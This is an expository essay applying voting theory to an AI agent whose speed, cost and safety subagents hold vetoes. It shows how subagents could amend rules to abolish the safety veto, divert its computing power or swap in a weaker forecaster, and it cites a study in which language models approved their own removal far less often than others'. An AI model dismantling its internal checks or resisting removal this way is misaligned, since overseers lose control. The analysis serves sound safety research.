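A separate, higher threshold for amendments can solve this. Barberà and Jackson prove that majority rule for ordinary business, combined with unanimous consent for changing that rule, is always self-stable. Majority rule gives members the most wins in total, so no other threshold can give every member more, and at least one member will refuse the change. A two-thirds requirement isn't always enough. In a committee of sixteen where five members support 1% of changes and eleven support 99%, the eleven want a threshold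 below a majority, and they have more than the two-thirds of votes needed to adopt it.

A high voting threshold gives little protection if a smaller majority can change it. Until 2000, California required a two-thirds vote for school bonds, but a simple majority could change that requirement. That year, voters lowered it to 55%, with 53.4% in favor.

### Three members with a veto each

The delivery van's speed, cost and safety members each hold a veto over ordinary actions. Suppose speed and cost each support 90% of proposals and safety supports 10%, independently of one another. In Barberà and Jackson's model, each member then gets its way this often:

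| Ordinary rule | Speed | Cost | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three must agree | 18.1% | 18.1% | 98.1% |
| Any two can decide | 91% | 91% | 27% |

If any two members can amend the rules, speed and cost will switch to the second rule at once. Safety can block every trip, but it can't block the amendment that abolishes its veto. If all three must agree to an amendment, safety will refuse unless the other two offer it something in return. They can offer a lot, because together they gain about twice as many wins as safety loses. If they have something that safety values more than its veto, such as better brakes on every trip, safety will trade the veto away, just as John and David traded in their contract.

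The amendment rule needs protection too. If two members can change it, they can first lower the amendment threshold to two and then remove the veto. Barberà and Jackson avoid this problem by assuming, in effect, that the same threshold applies to changing the amendment rule itself.

A member may even give up its veto without getting a concession in return. If three members each independently support half of all proposals, each gets its way 62.5% of the time when all must agree and 75% of the time when any two can decide. All three would therefore vote for majority rule, even if the change required unanimity. A draft constitution for the European Union allowed a similar change, in which the member states' leaders could unanimously let ministers decide by qualified majority on matters that had required unanimity.

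This result depends on counting every win equally. A member does better with its veto if it values stopping an unwanted change more than twice as much as passing a wanted one. A safety member might well have such preferences.

Some evidence suggests that language models would vote as speed, cost and safety do in the first example. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), models that share a simulated resource propose rules and vote on them. Qwen 3.5 122B approved 85% of its own proposals to remove another agent, but 3% of its proposals to remove itself. Adding a note about communal duty to the instructions raised agents' willingness to accept their own removal by about 36 percentage points, while a note about self-interest lowered it by 14. A model with a veto may therefore be easy to remove if the other members can edit its instructions.

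### Why dictatorship keeps itself

In Barberà and Jackson's model, the existing rule stays in place unless enough members vote against it. Koray (2000), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, set a stricter condition. Voters must choose among several options and also choose the rule for doing so, and they rank the available rules by the option each would pick. A rule is self-selective if it picks itself when applied to those rankings, with ties broken in its favour. It is universally self-selective if it does this for any voter preferences and any set of rival rules.

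The Borda count, which gives each option points for its place in every voter's ranking, isn't universally self-selective. Koray and Slinko show this in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* with three voters and five options. Two voters rank the options *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*, and the third ranks them *e*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*. With 4 points for first place and 0 for last, *b* beats *a* by 9 points to 8. A dictatorship of the first voter would choose *a*, which two of the three voters prefer to *b*. So if the voters use the Borda count to choose between the Borda count and this dictatorship, the dictatorship wins.

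Koray proved that with three or more options, dictatorships are the only universally self-selective rules that are neutral (they treat all options alike) and that pick any option every voter ranks first.

Universal self-selectivity is a severe test because a rule must choose itself over every conceivable rival, including absurd ones. Koray and Slinko therefore allowed only rivals that always pick a Pareto-optimal option. Besides dictatorship, the only kind of rule that then passed picks the Pareto-optimal option that a particular voter likes least.

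The van's committee isn't neutral, because its vetoes favour whatever it is already doing, so Koray's theorem doesn't cover it. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, drops neutrality and also allows rules that give voters unequal power. As in Barberà and Jackson's model, voters want to get their way as often as possible, and the existing rule decides whether to replace itself. One theorem concerns voters who each support half of all proposals, independently of one another. If indifferent voters may vote either way, dictatorship is the only rule sure to survive. (The theorem covers rules under which extra support never defeats a proposal and a unanimous vote always prevails.)

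In this model, a committee of three could lose its vetoes and end up with a dictator in four steps.

| Rule | Speed | Cost | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three must agree | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Any two can decide | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Speed and cost must both agree | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Speed or cost alone can pass a change | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Speed decides alone | 100% | 50% | 50% |

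All three members gain from the first step. The second needs only two votes, and the speed and cost members lose nothing by excluding the safety member. They also lose nothing by the third step, after which the speed member can take the fourth alone. The second and third steps happen only if indifferent members vote for change. If they voted to keep the existing rule, the committee would stop at majority rule. Requiring all three votes for amendments would also stop it at majority rule, because the safety member would block the second step, but the first step would already have removed the vetoes.

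Gafni also considers voters who look ahead. A safety member that foresaw its exclusion would refuse the first step, because it would get its way 62.5% of the time by refusing and only 50% once excluded. But if each member were equally likely to become the dictator, all of them would still take the first step, because each would expect to get its way about 67% of the time at the end.

Another of Gafni's theorems identifies the weighted voting rules that survive whatever the voters expect, as long as they share the same expectations and keep the existing rule when indifferent. Under these rules, every winning group contains one or two members who could have won without the rest. A committee of two qualifies if each member has a veto, but a committee of three with the same vetoes doesn't. When two members disagree, exactly one of them gets its way under any rule, so they can't both gain from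 a change. With three members, one member's veto can block the other two, who could both gain from a change.

John and David were a committee of two, and they still gained from waiving their vetoes. They cared how much they liked each pizza, whereas Gafni's voters care only how often they win. The theorem therefore does not apply to a pair of subagents with goals like John and David's.

Gafni doubts that a separate amendment rule offers much protection in practice, because ordinary votes can cover budgets, appointments and emergencies, and whoever controls these can often make the amendment rule meaningless. In the van, if reallocating computing power needs only two votes, the speed and cost subagents could leave the safety subagent's veto in place but take away the computing power that subagent uses to check routes.

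### Removing a check on purpose

Voters sometimes remove a check even though they know what it protects them from. In 1999, 72% of voters in a Venezuelan referendum approved a constitution that moved powers from the legislature to the president. Voters approved similar changes in Ecuador in 2008, with 64% in favor, and in Bolivia in 2009, with 61%. Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2013) argue in *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* that voters do this because checks can make a president cheaper to bribe.

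Suppose taxes raise 100 units of money. A president from the poor majority who faces no checks keeps 20 and gives the majority 80. If a legislature can stop the president from keeping anything, the majority gets all 100. But a president who gains nothing from office is easy to bribe, and in one version of the model, a bribe from the rich leaves the majority with nothing. If the chance of such a bribe is above 20%, the majority expects less than 80 with the check, so it votes to remove it. The rich can't profitably bribe the unchecked president, who already has his or her preferred combination of private gain and redistribution.

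An incorruptible court can keep the majority from removing the check. The majority removes the check when the chance of a bribe is 30%, but keeps it if the court prevents half of all bribes, which lowers the chance to 15%.

The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. In all three countries, presidents who wanted more power argued that an oligarchy controlled politicians. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that these presidents never explicitly argued that checks make a president cheaper to buy.

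This is speculative, but something similar might happen to an AI agent with an internal check. If the safety member's veto leaves the speed member with almost nothing, a toll company might win its cooperation with a small favour. The van's owners might then decide they are better off without the veto. By analogy with the court, a separate monitor that nobody could bribe would give the owners a reason to keep the veto.

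### An agent with no wish to rewrite itself

The corresponding question for an agent that already maximizes expected utility is whether it would choose to replace its own way of deciding. Demski and colleagues prove that one kind of updateless agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. This agent chooses a complete policy in advance, which specifies its response to every situation it might face. Some of these responses are self-modifications, which fix what the agent will do in certain other situations.

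The theorem assumes that a policy's expected utility depends only on the behaviour it leads to, a condition called Policy Fairness. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it. If the first would have the agent rewrite itself to turn left at a certain junction, the second just has it turn left there. If an observer could see the rewriting, the second policy has the agent make the same visible motions without changing itself. Under Policy Fairness, the two policies have the same expected utility, so the agent can't strictly prefer the first.

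The agent could still be indifferent and modify itself anyway. Policy Fairness can also fail, for example if a partner will merge only with agents that have a single utility function. Such a partner rewards an agent's design and not just its behaviour, which would give an agent without a single utility function a reason to adopt one.

Demski and colleagues find the theorem unsatisfying. A realistic agent can't work out every response in advance, so it has to trust later decisions that it can't yet predict. They therefore also study an agent that chooses each response separately, which can settle for a worse outcome. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it is more than two-thirds sure that its other press will be red, it presses red, even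 though pressing green twice would earn more. It would then have a reason to turn itself into an agent that chooses whole policies.

One of their theorems about this second agent assumes that it never faces such traps. In another, the agent knows its decision rule but not which actions the rule will produce. This theorem requires that each self-modification change only one response, and that the agent not underestimate how good a future choice will be before it knows what the choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They call all these results mathematical sketches.

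Their warning that a desirable property rarely persists alone applies especially to a veto. Whether safety's veto keeps working depends on safety's goal, its accident forecasts, its access to information and the code that carries out its refusals. The members could change any of these without mentioning the veto. Safety might, for example, approve a faster accident forecaster without realizing that it misses ice at night. The veto would still be in the program, but it would no longer stop the van on icy nights.

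### What a theorem about committees would have to assume

Neither these theorems nor Lee and colleagues' theory of composite agents covers a committee with vetoes that can rewrite its own program. The earlier examples suggest what a theorem covering this case would need, though this is again inference.

The short proof still works if the members choose a complete policy together and stick to it. Each member is indifferent between rewriting the program and behaving as the rewritten program would, so they never all strictly prefer to rewrite it. But members who plan this way can agree in advance when not to use their vetoes, and the vetoes would then stop blocking anything even though the program stayed the same. The planning van did the equivalent when it accepted both switches.

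The proof fails if the members vote again at every step. John and David, for example, would then break their promises, so both strictly prefer to rewrite the program and bind themselves.

A theorem could instead assume that no available change would benefit every member. If every change also needs unanimous consent, at least one member will always refuse, and the program will stay as it is. The assumption that no change benefits everyone is demanding, because members with different forecasts or different patience can usually find a deal that they all expect to gain from. If members have the same beliefs and can toss coins and rewrite the program to follow any policy, the assumption holds only when their arrangement already maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, as in a merger. The committee would then keep its program, but it would already behave like a single utility maximizer.

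Adding the assumption that one member won't give up its veto on any terms could avoid this, but that comes close to assuming the conclusion. The theorem would also need the assumptions that every change goes to a vote and that learning doesn't alter the members' goals.

A safety member with a secure veto over amendments still has to judge which ones are safe. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic check that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement to a program and reject everything else. For any such check, they construct a proposed program that runs the check on itself, then fails its task if accepted and succeeds if rejected, so the check is wrong either way. A check can avoid accepting bad changes by rejecting everything, but that is gridlock. If it instead requires a proof that each change is an improvement, it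 will miss infinitely many real improvements.

Testing proposals under a time limit avoids this contradiction but allows a slower failure. Suppose an agent can solve ten tasks, but none within the limit, so its test score is 0. Each update enables it to solve one more task in time but makes it unable to solve another at all. After five updates, its score has risen to 5, but it can solve only five of the ten tasks. A safety member that relied on this test would approve every update. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the test with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss.
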